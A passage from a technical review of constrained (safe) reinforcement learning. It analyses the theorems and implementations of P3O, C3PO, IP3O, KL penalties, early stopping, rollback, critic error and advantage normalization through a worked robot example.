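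The leaning robot recovers even more slowly. Its mean absolute cost advantage is 0.06, so the clipped estimate can fall by at most 1.2 units of cost return. If the robot stops leaning, the surrogate cost falls by 3.3, but P3O's clipped estimate falls by only 0.9. This is less than 1.2 because the lower-cost action already has a probability of 0.90, so its ratio can't exceed 1.11.

While $L_C$ stays positive, the maximum in the penalty has no effect, and P3O weights cost by a fixed factor $\kappa$. An action whose reward advantage is more than 20 times its cost advantage can still become more likely, even though the robot is over the limit. CPO's recovery step avoids this because it ignores reward. P3O needs no separate recovery rule, which Zhang, Shen and colleagues count as an advantage, but its loss doesn't guarantee that the cost falls.

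### What P3O's theorems cover

The first theorem, on exactness, states that a penalized problem and a constrained problem have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem. With one cost, this multiplier is the extra reward that the best policy could earn if the limit rose by one unit. If an extra unit of cost near the limit adds 3 units of reward, a $\kappa$ of 20 is large enough. If it adds 25, each unit of violation near the limit earns 5 more units of reward than the penalty subtracts, so the solution to the penalized problem exceeds the limit.

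Both problems in the theorem use the states that the new policy visits. By the exact identity, the constrained problem is the original CMDP, which maximizes the true return while keeping the true cost return at 25 or below. Its solution is safe by definition, but no batch from the old policy contains the data needed to find it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues call the penalized version intractable for the same reason. Their theorem shows that the penalty is a valid way to write the whole problem, but it doesn't cover a P3O update.

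The proof also has two gaps. The first is that it allows $\kappa$ to equal the multiplier, which is not quite enough. Suppose each unit of cost adds exactly 2 units of reward and $\kappa$ is 2. A policy with a cost of 25 and a reward of 50 then has the same penalized score as one with a cost of 40 and a reward of 80, so the penalized problem has unsafe solutions that the constrained one lacks. A slightly larger $\kappa$ removes them. The second gap, which is harder to close, is that the proof assumes the constrained optimum also minimizes the Lagrangian. This holds for suitable convex problems but can fail when the variables are the weights of a neural network.

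The second theorem bounds the error from replacing the new policy's states with the old policy's. For $m$ costs, the proof gives

$$(1+\kappa m)\,\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest of the worst-state advantages for reward and cost, and $\delta$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. The error is therefore of order $\kappa m\sqrt\delta$. With $\kappa=20$, one cost, a divergence of 0.01 and worst-state advantages of 0.05, it can be as large as 14.7. The penalty itself can never exceed 15, because the robot's cost return is at most 75 over the limit. In units of cost return, the error in the cost term is at most 70, the same margin as CPO's.

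The exactness theorem requires $\kappa$ to exceed an unknown multiplier, but the error bound in the other theorem grows with $\kappa$. One version of P3O starts with a smaller $\kappa$ and raises it at every gradient step up to a maximum. Zhang, Shen and colleagues also normalize the advantages, and found that a fixed $\kappa$ then worked well across tasks.

The error bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small. Zhang, Shen and colleagues rely on the clip to keep the new policy close to the old one, but the clip doesn't guarantee this. In the example of the robot that leans, walks or sprints, the recorded ratio can be 1.2 while the KL divergence is about 1.5. If that happened in every state, the bound would be 12 times larger than at a divergence of 0.01. P3O's pseudocode also stops the update when the average KL divergence leaves a set range, which was 0 to 0.01 in the experiments. This stop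 addresses $\delta$ directly, but the algorithm keeps the policy that triggered it.

Neither theorem includes the clip, so neither applies to the solution of the implemented loss. Exactness can fail completely for that loss. For example, when the cost return is 35 and the clipped term can't fall below 0.04, no value of $\kappa$ produces a policy that satisfies the clipped constraint. The one-sided property of the cost clip does hold for the implemented loss, but it gives a bound on true cost only after someone has checked the sign of $L_C$ and the size of the KL divergence for the finished policy.

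### C-TRPO and C3PO keep a distance from the limit

P3O lets the surrogate cost reach the limit in one update. C-TRPO, a trust-region algorithm, prevents this by narrowing the trust region as the cost approaches the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes C-TRPO and derives a first-order version, C3PO.

Let $u=b-J_C(\pi)$ be the part of the limit that the current policy leaves unused, and let $x$ be the surrogate rise in cost as a fraction of $u$. C-TRPO adds a barrier to the usual divergence:

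$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}+\beta\,\big(-x-\log(1-x)\big)\le\delta$$

Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the barrier. As $x$ approaches 1, the barrier term goes to infinity, so every policy in this trust region has a surrogate cost strictly below the limit. With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, one update can use at most 13.5% of $u$. A robot with a cost return of 20 and a limit of 25 could reach a surrogate cost of about 20.7. The barrier moves with each update, so the cost can approach 25 gradually.

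C3PO is named after the central path, which in optimization is the path that a barrier method's solutions follow through the safe region to the constrained optimum. Such a method first solves the problem with a strong barrier, which keeps the solution well inside the limit, and then weakens the barrier step by step. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the limit too early is more likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum, and that following the central path helps avoid this.

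C-TRPO's barrier applies to surrogate cost, so a change in the states visited can still take the true cost over the limit. The barrier is then undefined, and C-TRPO has to switch to a recovery mode that minimizes cost without regard to reward. C3PO replaces the barrier with a penalty that is defined everywhere. It penalizes an update only when the surrogate rise in cost exceeds

$$\min(u,\ w\,u)$$

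where $w$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. In the experiments of Milosevic and colleagues it was 0.05, with a $\kappa$ of 30. If the robot's cost return is 20, the penalty starts at a surrogate cost of 20.25. At 24, it starts at 24.05. If every update used its full allowance and the surrogate were accurate, the robot would need 45 updates to use 90% of the original 5 units.

When the cost return is already over the limit, $u$ is negative and is therefore the smaller of the two numbers. The penalty then requires the cost return to come all the way down to 25, as in P3O. This lets C3PO allow unsafe policies during training without a separate recovery step. C3PO also uses P3O's cost clip, so it has the same limit on how far one update can lower the clipped cost.

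When the robot is below the limit, the allowance leaves some room for errors in the surrogate. If the true cost after an update is 1 unit higher than the surrogate cost, the robot stays under the limit as long as $u$ was at least 1.05. This room shrinks as the robot approaches the limit, so it doesn't replace a fixed safety margin. The worst-case bound is still about 94 for an update from a cost return of 24 with a KL radius of 0.01.

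The exactness proof for C3PO is better suited to practice than P3O's because it compares problems that use the old policy's states. Both surrogates are linear in the action probabilities, so the problem is convex when every probability can change independently. Milosevic and colleagues show that a sufficiently large $\kappa$ then gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. They also show that C3PO's linear limit can match the barrier for updates that don't lower the surrogate cost. A $w$ of 0.05 corresponds to a limit of about 0.0013 on the barrier term.

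These results assume an explicit limit on KL divergence and no clipping. The implemented loss replaces that limit with PPO's clip, the pseudocode does not stop updates based on KL divergence, and using a neural network makes the problem nonconvex. The results therefore do not prove exactness for the loss that C3PO minimizes. As with P3O, a non-positive penalty term implies that the surrogate cost is within its limit, and C3PO's limit is stricter than P3O's.

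Milosevic and colleagues focus mainly on whether the final policy is safe, and they list theoretical guarantees as future work. They describe the algorithm as strictly feasible during training, but this can only be an empirical claim, and the average final cost exceeded the limit on two of their eight tasks.

### IP3O rewards a distance from the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to the sudden start of P3O's penalty. Their algorithm, IP3O, replaces $\max(0,x)$ with a smooth function of the estimated excess $x$:

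$$\mathrm{CELU}(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x<0\end{cases}$$

Above the limit, the penalty grows linearly, as before. Below the limit it is negative, so the agent still gains from lowering its cost. The slope there is $e^{x/\alpha}$, which shrinks quickly as the cost falls and keeps the agent from becoming too cautious. With $\alpha=0.5$, it is 0.14 at 1 unit below the limit and 0.00005 at 5 units below.

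IP3O's penalty factor is also 20, but the published loss measures $x$ in units of cost return, while the reward term is a per-step average. At a discount of 0.99, this makes cost 100 times more expensive than in P3O, before any normalization of the advantages. Suppose each unit of cost buys one unit of reward. The published loss, without clipping, then has its optimum at

$$x=-\alpha\log 2000\approx-3.8$$

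The robot would settle at a surrogate cost of about 21.2. Its margin below the cost limit is proportional to $\alpha$, so it would be 0.8 units at $\alpha=0.1$. This fits an experiment by Hazra and colleagues in which $\alpha=0.1$ led to frequent violations and $\alpha=0.5$ worked better.

The same example contradicts Hazra and colleagues' first theorem. They claim that a sufficiently large penalty factor gives the same solutions as the constrained problem, whose optimum in this example is at 25. The proof fails just below the limit, where the CELU function is close to $x$ and therefore negative. Multiplying it by a factor larger than the multiplier gives a smaller result than the proof requires. In the appendix, they write that the cost term continues to change the policy below the limit and restricts the optimal reward. This margin may be good for safety, but it means that the penalized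 and constrained problems have different solutions.

Their second theorem accounts for this effect. It assumes a cutoff $h$ that ends the incentive once the CELU function is close to its minimum of $-\alpha$, and it adds $|\alpha\log h|$ times the penalty factor to the error bound for each cost. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $h=0.01$, this adds 46. Hazra and colleagues left the cutoff out of their experiments, and without it the term has no finite value. The rest of the bound contains the same $\sqrt\delta$ as P3O's. The pseudocode has a KL stop, but they say they used PPO's clipped updates in practice, so neither theorem covers the implemented algorithm.

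Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze the effect of an early penalty more directly in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. Their penalty is a logarithmic barrier that continues as a straight line near and beyond the limit. They bound the resulting gap from the constrained optimum by $m/\tau$ plus a term for an exploration bonus, where a larger $\tau$ makes the barrier sharper. Their analysis also assumes an explicit KL constraint.

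IP3O's published clip can also understate the cost, because it takes the larger of $r$ and its clipped value before multiplying by the cost advantage. This gives the same result as P3O when the advantage is positive, but when the advantage is negative it selects the smaller of the two products instead of the larger. At a ratio of 0.5 and a cost advantage of −0.3, the true contribution is −0.15, but IP3O's formula gives −0.24.

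The error can hide a violation. Suppose the leaning robot starts with a cost return of 12 and its probability of leaning rises from 0.10 to 0.50 in every state. The surrogate cost is then 25.3, and P3O's formula gives the same value, but IP3O's formula gives 24.6, which is under the limit. Multiplying by the advantage before taking the maximum would restore the one-sided property without extra data.

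## Sampled KL penalties and early stopping

The theorems behind P3O, C3PO and IP3O all need a small KL divergence between the old and new policies, which clipping doesn't ensure. First-order algorithms have three cheap ways to control the divergence more directly:

| Device | What the algorithm computes | On which states | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Mean KL divergence times a weight $\beta$, subtracted from the objective | All states in the minibatch | At every gradient step |
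| Per-state filter | KL divergence in each state, compared with $\delta$ | Each state in the minibatch separately | At every gradient step, by dropping the states above $\delta$ |
| Early stop | Mean KL divergence, compared with $\delta$ | The minibatch or the whole batch | After a gradient step or a full pass over the data |

### The penalty weight that theory requires

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed the penalty as an alternative to the clip. This second variant of PPO maximizes

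$$\mathbb{E}[r\,A]-\beta\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$$

At a discount of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the TRPO penalty that keeps the return from falling has a weight of 39,600. That weight applies to a total return. PPO's objective is an average per step, so the comparable weight is 1% of that, or 396. Pinsker's inequality would allow half as much, 198. Schulman and colleagues tested fixed weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and applied them to the mean KL divergence, whereas the theorem requires the maximum over all states. Even the full weight would protect only the reward, because PPO's objective contains no cost.

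The small weights still helped in practice. On seven simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the best fixed penalty weight scored 0.72, compared with −0.39 without a penalty or clipping. Clipping scored 0.82.

Using the theoretical weight can make training worse. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), which concerns learning a reward function from demonstrations, compares it with an adaptive weight between 0.001 and 10 on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The theoretical weight was about 111,374, even with a discount of 0.9. It gave a mean KL divergence of 649 and a final reward of 19, compared with 226 and 314 for the adaptive weight. Both divergences are far above a radius of 0.01. An exact optimizer would have moved the policy less under the heavier penalty, but gradient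 steps probably overshoot the minimum of such a steep penalty.

### Why a tuned weight sets no radius

A penalty makes the optimizer trade divergence against reward, so a larger possible gain leads to a larger step. For small steps, the KL divergence of the best policy is about

$$\frac{g^\top H^{-1}g}{2\beta^2}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[rA]$ and $H$ is the Fisher information matrix. Doubling all the advantages makes it four times as large.

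Suppose the robot leans with probability 0.10 in every state, and leaning has a reward advantage of 0.9. With $\beta=3$, the best policy leans with probability 0.14, at a KL divergence of 0.007. If the advantages are three times as large, the best policy leans with probability 0.32, and the divergence is 0.13. Normalizing the advantages removes this dependence on scale, but the policy change still depends on how many gradient steps the optimizer takes and how the network responds to them.

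An adaptive version of the penalty adjusts $\beta$ between updates. If an update's mean KL divergence is more than 1.5 times a target, the algorithm doubles $\beta$, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, the algorithm halves $\beta$. With a target of 0.01, the robot's $\beta$ would rise from 3 to 6, but only after the update with a divergence of 0.13. From the same starting policy, a weight of 6 would still give a divergence of 0.02. Schulman and colleagues report that updates rarely missed the target by a wide margin. Their best adaptive setting scored 0.74, slightly above the best fixed weight.

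Measurements in *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) suggest that adapting the penalty weight can work well on typical updates. The paper tracks the KL divergence over a million steps on four control tasks. TRPO stayed at its radius of 0.01, while PPO exceeded 0.04 on most tasks. The paper's own algorithm, which adapts the weight, stayed just below 0.04 with a seventh of TRPO's computation. But for the speed-limited robot, increasing the divergence from 0.01 to 0.04 raises the margin in Proposition 2 from 70 to 140.

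Another option is to penalize the square root of the KL divergence, which appears in the bound. *Policy Optimization for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports better results with this penalty than with KL itself, using a similar rule to double or halve the weight. A fixed weight would be even harder to choose with this penalty, because for short steps the penalty and the gain both grow in proportion to the step's length. For the leaning robot, with the divergence averaged over the new policy's actions, a weight of 0.43 keeps gradient ascent at the old policy if its steps are tiny, while a weight of 0.40 lets the probability of leaning rise to 0.995.

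### Filtering states and stopping early

FOCOPS (Zhang et al.) uses a fixed KL penalty weight of 1.5, drops any state whose KL divergence exceeds $\delta$, and stops the update when the mean KL divergence exceeds $\delta$.

The filter has the same weakness as the clip, since dropping a state does not keep its divergence from growing. Dropping the state also removes its KL penalty, which would otherwise pull the policy back. The robot in the earlier example leans with probability 0.10 on level ground and 0.90 on slopes, and one network weight shifts the log-odds equally in both. With a radius of 0.01, the level-ground states drop out when the probability of leaning there reaches about 0.145. The divergence on slopes is only 0.006 at that point, so updates from the slope states can keep raising the same weight. When the slope states also reach the radius, the divergence on level ground is 0.018.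 An early stop might prevent this, but if level ground is rare, its divergence barely affects the mean that triggers the stop.

FOCOPS checks the mean KL divergence after each policy step. When the check fails, the policy is already outside the trust region, and the algorithm keeps that policy. Under a literal reading of the published outline, a failed check ends only the current pass over the data, so the next pass could take another step before the check fails again.

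The overshoot is larger when checks are less frequent. Sun and colleagues' ESPO algorithm checks after each pass whether the mean of $|r-1|$ exceeds 0.25. This mean grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved, so it could be 0.2 after one pass and 0.4 after the next. The average TV would then be 0.2 and the robot's margin would be 198. Even a policy exactly at the threshold has a margin of 124. When several workers train in parallel, ESPO uses the smallest of their estimates, so it continues until every worker's estimate is above the threshold.

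Early stopping controls typical updates better than clipping alone. When Sun and colleagues added a stop at an estimated KL divergence of 0.01 to clipped PPO, the probability ratios stayed well bounded on all four tasks where they compared the ranges. Reward also improved considerably on several tasks.

### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. TRPO and PPO average the log-ratio over the old policy's actions, written KL(old‖new). CPO's theory and FOCOPS average it over the new policy's actions, written KL(new‖old). Either direction bounds total variation distance through Pinsker's inequality, but the two penalize different policy changes.

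KL(new‖old) is more sensitive than KL(old‖new) to actions the old policy rarely took. If an action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, KL(new‖old) is 0.148 and KL(old‖new) is 0.046. If the probability falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the two values swap. For a Gaussian policy, KL(new‖old) penalizes widening the distribution more than narrowing it, and KL(old‖new) does the opposite.

For safety, the more worrying change is usually a rise in the probability of actions whose costs have rarely been recorded. The ratio ranges of Wang and colleagues use KL(old‖new), and with a radius of 0.01 they let an action with a probability of 0.001 become 13.5 times as likely. Under KL(new‖old), the same radius lets it become 8.2 times as likely. The direction of the KL divergence may matter less for reward. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) tested PPO with each penalty on a simulated lunar lander,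 using a weight of 1 and four random seeds. PPO scored 109 and 102 with the two penalties, and 175 without a penalty.

### Exact divergences and sampled estimates

For common policy types, the divergence in a given state has an exact formula. If the old and new policies are Gaussian with means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\frac{(\mu'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

in both directions. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) uses this formula to choose thresholds: 0.005 allows the mean to move by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 0.125 allows half of one. A radius of 0.01 allows 0.14 standard deviations for a single motor command. With several independent motor commands, the divergences add up.

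Some code instead averages $-\log r$ over the recorded actions, which estimates KL(old‖new) because those actions came from the old policy. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. If the probability of leaning rises from 0.10 to 0.13, KL(old‖new) is 0.0043, but the standard deviation of one sample is 0.089. An estimate from 64 samples is negative about 31% of the time, and a stopping rule based on it could easily miss an overshoot.

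Averaging $r-1-\log r$, which is never negative, instead of $-\log r$ reduces the noise. Both averages estimate the same divergence if the old policy gives some probability to every action the new one uses, because $r-1$ then has mean zero over the old policy's actions. In the leaning example, the standard deviation falls to 0.011. The exact formula reduces the noise further, leaving only the noise from which states are in the batch.

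### Checking the finished update

None of these methods guarantees that the new policy stays within a set radius of the old one, but the check after the update works with all of them, up to sampling error, if the batch covers enough of the old policy's states.

Suppose the robot's cost return is 20, the surrogate predicts a rise of 2, and the average TV is 0.07, roughly the most that a KL divergence of 0.01 allows. The bound on the new cost return is

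$$20+2+990\times0.07\approx91$$

out of a possible 100. To show that the policy is under the limit of 25, the average TV would have to be 0.003 or less. For any larger value, the limit of 5 on the rise that follows from the exact identity is tighter.

The check can also show whether an algorithm's own theorem applies. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives cost constraints that include divergence terms, then drops those terms and relies on a separate divergence limit $\delta$. The practical algorithm replaces that limit with PPO's clip. The paper's bound on constraint violations assumes the divergence is at most $\delta$ and the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraint, so one would have to measure the divergence and the surrogate cost before using the bound.

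The average in the bound gives early steps more weight, but code usually weights all recorded states equally. Suppose TV is 0.2 during the first 69 steps of a 1,000-step episode and zero afterwards. The plain average is 0.014, which gives a margin of 14. The discounted average is 0.1, so the true margin is 99. Weighting each recorded state by $\gamma^t$ gives the discounted average.

Measuring TV is also safer than measuring KL. TV lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 15,000 independent states, we can be 95% confident that the true average is at most 0.01 above the estimate. That still leaves an uncertainty of 10 units of cost return, and reducing it to 1 unit would take 1.5 million states. States from the same episode are not independent, so a real batch would have to be larger. Mean KL has no comparable guarantee without further assumptions, because a single rare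 state can have an arbitrarily large divergence.

### Rolling back to the last accepted policy

An algorithm that stores a copy of its weights can undo a step that exceeds its limits. After each gradient step, it computes the surrogate cost and the mean KL divergence on the whole batch. If both are within their limits, it saves the new weights. Otherwise, it restores the last saved copy and ends the update. The checks need extra network evaluations but no new episodes or matrix solves. Checking less often saves computation, but a failed check may then discard more progress.

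Rollback lets a first-order method use CPO's test. If the old policy is under the cost limit, Proposition 2 applies up to sampling error. If it is over the limit, the test can instead require the surrogate cost to fall, as in CPO's recovery step. The algorithm should also restore the optimizer's earlier momentum, or part of the rejected step will carry into the next update.

Rejecting steps is an established idea. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) combines stochastic gradient steps with a test that accounts for noise in the estimated return when accepting or rejecting each trial policy. Among constrained methods, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), CPO and the 2025 version of ACPO follow each update with a backtracking line search.

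Little evidence shows how much the test improves safety in practice. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) tested CPO without the line search at a radius of 0.01. Without it, reward varied more between runs, especially on the point-mass Circle task, but the agent learned to meet its constraints slightly faster. The paper suggests that the line search makes learning more cautious by shortening steps, and that it would matter less with a smaller radius.

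*Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (Zentner, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces FixPO, an algorithm that repairs an update instead of undoing it. FixPO first trains with a KL penalty whose weight adapts at every gradient step, aiming for a third of the permitted divergence. It then checks the divergence at every state in the batch. If any state exceeds the limit, FixPO takes a step that only reduces KL divergence, and it repeats the check until all states are within the limit. On one walking task, these repairs took 5 to 10 extra steps per update, after 160 ordinary ones.

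When Zentner and colleagues removed the repair phase, reward was higher on most tasks, but some runs performed poorly because the penalty did not reliably enforce the trust region. The repair phase fixes this only for the sampled states, and the proof does not bound how long it takes. Performance was about the same for trust-region radii from 0.1 to 0.5, all at least ten times the robot's radius. Even at 0.1, the robot's margin would be 221. FixPO also has no cost constraint, so a policy can pass FixPO's check in every sampled state and still have a surrogate cost above the limit.

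## Errors in the critic and in the cost estimates

The bounds so far assume that the cost advantage of each action and the current policy's cost return are known. An algorithm has to estimate the advantages with a critic and the return from a batch of episodes. The critic's error matters less as the policy change gets smaller, but an error in the estimated return carries over in full to every update, however small.

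### A bound that holds for any critic

Achiam and colleagues proved their main theorem for any function $f$ of the state, so it also covers a critic that is wrong. Let $e_f=c+\gamma f(s')-f(s)$ be the critic's one-step error for cost. The theorem then gives

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-1)\,e_f\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_f}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}]$$

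where both expectations use the old policy's data. The new quantity $\epsilon_f$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the mean one-step error under the new policy's actions. If $f$ is the true value, $\epsilon_f$ equals $\epsilon_C$ and the formula is Corollary 2. If $f$ is wrong, the predicted change in the first term may be wrong too, but the second term grows enough to cover the mistake.

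For example, suppose the robot leans with probability 0.10 in every state, leaning has a cost advantage of 0.3, and an update raises the probability to 0.13. The true surrogate cost rises by 1. Now suppose the critic underestimates the future cost of every state that follows a lean by 1 unit and is right about all other states. Leaning then appears to reduce cost, and the surrogate predicts that cost will fall by 2. The error appears one step later, when the robot is in one of those states and the costs exceed the estimate. This raises $\epsilon_f$ from 0.01 to 0.88, and the margin from 6 to 523. The bound still holds but is useless, because the cost return can't exceed 100.

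The effect of the critic's error depends on how the error varies between successive states. If the error is at most $H$ in every state, $\epsilon_f$ can exceed $\epsilon_C$ by up to $(1+\gamma)H$. With $H=1$ and a KL radius of 0.01, the robot's margin could grow from 70 to about 2,860. If the error is instead exactly 1 in every state, it adds at most 0.01 to $\epsilon_f$, and the margin is at most 84.

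If $H$ is known, we can get a tighter bound by applying Corollary 2 with the true values and adding the largest possible error in the predicted change, $2\gamma H\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}]/(1-\gamma)$. In the leaning example, this gives a total margin of 12 instead of 523. The general theorem doesn't require the true values, but it still requires the worst state's mean one-step error, and a batch may not include that state.

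Achiam and colleagues also point out that the bound is exact when $f$ is the new policy's own value function. The margin therefore depends on how much the critic differs from that function, and it remains even when the critic is perfect for the old policy. Using the new policy's value function is impractical because the optimizer would need a separate critic for every candidate policy.

Their proof rests on an identity that they call "aesthetically satisfying":

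$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[f(s_0)]+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e_f]$$

It also gives a simple test of the critic. If the critic's average estimate at the start of an episode is 20 and its discounted average one-step error is 0.03, the true cost return is 23. The test can miss errors that cancel, such as an underestimate on gravel and an overestimate on a firm floor.

### Advantage estimates that blend many steps

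The theorem uses one-step errors, whereas most algorithms use GAE. Yang and colleagues derived a bound for this case as part of their work on CUP, and describe it as the first rigorous extension of the surrogates to GAE. Writing $\lambda$ for $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ and $|S|$ for the number of states, their margin contains the factor

$$\iota=\frac{\tilde\gamma\,\big(\gamma\lambda(|S|-1)+1\big)}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma\lambda)},\qquad \tilde\gamma=\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

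At $\lambda=0$, this factor is 99 and the bound reduces to CPO's. At $\lambda=0.95$ with 1,000 states, the factor is about 78,000. The margin is also multiplied by $1/(1-\tilde\gamma)$, which falls from 100 to about 6, so the full multiplier rises from 9,900 to about 466,000. For the same worst-state advantage, the robot's margin would grow from 70 to about 3,300. A robot with continuous positions and velocities has infinitely many states, so the bound gives no limit.

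The bound also fails at $\lambda=1$, where $\tilde\gamma$ is zero. The margin then disappears, and the factor in front of the mean cost advantage is 1. In the leaning example, the cost return rises by 1, but the bound allows a rise of only 0.01, the mean cost advantage. This is probably because the formula corrects only the first action for the change of policy, while the general theorem behind it also corrects later actions. CUP's sample-based cost constraint has the same factor. At $\lambda=0.95$, a predicted rise of 1 unit enters the constraint as about 0.06.

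GAE doesn't actually need a bound that depends on the number of states. Let $g(s)$ be the expected GAE sum when the robot starts in state $s$ and follows the old policy, and define a corrected critic $f'=f+\lambda g$. The expected GAE advantage is $e_f+\gamma\lambda g(s')$, and the one-step error of the corrected critic is

$$e_{f'}=e_f+\gamma\lambda\,g(s')-\lambda\,g(s)$$

The two differ only by $\lambda g(s)$, which doesn't depend on the action. In every state, $r-1$ averages to zero over the old policy's actions, so this difference doesn't change the surrogate. CPO's theorem therefore applies to GAE, with $f'$ in place of $f$ and the usual horizon factor.

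The corrected critic is also usually more accurate. If $h(s)$ is the original critic's error in state $s$, the corrected critic's error is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[h(s_l)\,|\,s_0=s\big]$$

This is a weighted sum of the errors in the states that follow. It shrinks isolated errors much more than errors that all states share:

| $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ | What remains of an error in one state that the robot doesn't revisit | What remains of an equal error in every state |
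|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 84% |
| 0.97 | 3% | 76% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

An error that is equal in every state does little harm, and GAE mostly removes the harmful errors, which differ between states. In the leaning example, the surrogate with $\lambda=0.95$ predicts a cost increase of 0.85, close to the true increase of 1, while the one-step surrogate predicts a decrease of 2. With GAE, the margin falls from 523 to 32.

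These calculations use exact expectations. With a finite batch, a larger $\lambda$ adds noise because the estimate includes the randomness of more steps. Noise makes a gradient estimate longer even if the estimate is right on average. If the true gradient has length 3 and the noise adds a perpendicular component of length 4, the estimate has length 5. This effect may explain the inflated cost gradients that Achiam and colleagues found at $\lambda=1$ for the ant and the humanoid. The choice of $\lambda$ made no difference for the point mass, whose episodes lasted at most 65 steps, compared with 500 for the ant and 1,000 for the humanoid.

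### Centring the cost advantages

The surrogate in CPO's theorem multiplies each one-step error by $r-1$, but code often multiplies the estimated advantage by $r$. The two agree when the advantages are exact, because the old policy's advantages average to zero, but they can differ greatly when the advantages are estimated.

Suppose every estimated cost advantage is within $\xi$ of the true one. Since the ratios average to 1, the error in the predicted change in cost is at most

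$$\frac{\xi}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ with } r,\qquad \frac{2\,\xi\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}]}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ with } r-1$$

For the robot, with $\xi=0.5$ and an average TV of 0.07, the limits are 50 and 7. The limit of 50 applies even when the policy doesn't change. If the critic underestimates every cost advantage by 0.5, the surrogate with $r$ predicts that keeping the old policy will lower the cost return by 50. An update that actually raises the cost return by 40 would then pass the cost test.

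Subtracting the batch mean from the advantages has nearly the same effect as using $r-1$. The two versions differ by the mean advantage times the gap between the average sampled ratio and 1. If the mean advantage is 0.5 and the ratios average 1.01, the difference is 0.5 units of cost return.

Centring also removes the expected effect of any error that depends only on the state, because $r-1$ averages to zero within each state. Errors that differ between actions remain. The limit of 7 is reached when the critic underestimates the cost of every action that becomes more likely and overestimates the cost of every action that becomes less likely. Optimization pushes the policy toward this case because it raises the probability of actions whose estimated cost is low. P3O's clip cannot correct such errors because it uses the same estimated advantages.

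### Dividing by the standard deviation

Many implementations also divide the advantages by their standard deviation so that one set of hyperparameters works across tasks. The division alone doesn't change the sign of a cost estimate, but a constrained loss compares that estimate with the room left under the limit. If the code divides only one of these by the standard deviation, it enforces a different limit.

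Suppose the robot's cost return is 15, which is 10 units below the limit of 25, and the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 2. In P3O's cost term, the 10 units of slack count as −0.10. A predicted rise of 20 units should add 0.20, but dividing the advantages by their standard deviation reduces this to 0.10. The sum is zero, so the loss applies no penalty to the update, even though its surrogate cost of 35 exceeds the limit.

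The effect reverses above the limit. At a cost return of 35, the penalty stops only when the surrogate predicts a fall of 20, twice what is needed. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss is too strict below the limit and too lenient above it. At exactly 25, both versions allow no rise. This kind of scaling can therefore break a guarantee for single updates without changing where training settles.

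Zhang, Shen and colleagues normalize P3O's advantages in this way but don't mention a matching change to the term for the remaining room under the cost limit. Dividing both the advantages and this term by the same standard deviation would leave the limit unchanged and only rescale the penalty factor.

OmniSafe avoids this problem because it centres cost advantages without dividing them by their standard deviation, although it can do both to reward advantages. However, its P3O loss has another mismatch. It adds the mean of $r\hat A_C$, a per-step quantity, directly to the measured cost minus the limit, omitting the published formula's factor of $1-\gamma$. It also doesn't clip the cost term.

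If we treat the measured cost as a discounted cost return, the different versions compare as follows:

| Cost term | Largest predicted rise without a penalty, starting 10 below the limit | Predicted fall needed to end the penalty, starting 10 above |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula, advantages in original units | 10 | 10 |
| Only the advantages divided by 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Advantages and remaining room both divided by 2 | 10 | 10 |
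| Factor $1-\gamma$ missing | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A change of 1,000 is impossible for the robot, so in practice the last version keeps the penalty off for the whole update if the measured cost is well below the limit, and on if it is well above. A penalty of zero therefore doesn't show that the new policy's surrogate cost is under the limit, although it does with the published formula. The method can still bring the cost down over many updates, much as an adaptive multiplier does.

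If PPO-Lagrangian code divides only the reward advantages by their standard deviation, the effective penalty per unit of cost, measured in reward, is $\nu$ times that deviation. If the deviation rises from 1 to 5 as a robot learns to run, the penalty becomes five times as large even if $\nu$ stays the same. The multiplier then has to adapt to changes in the scale of the reward advantages as well as changes in cost.

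### The estimate of the current cost return

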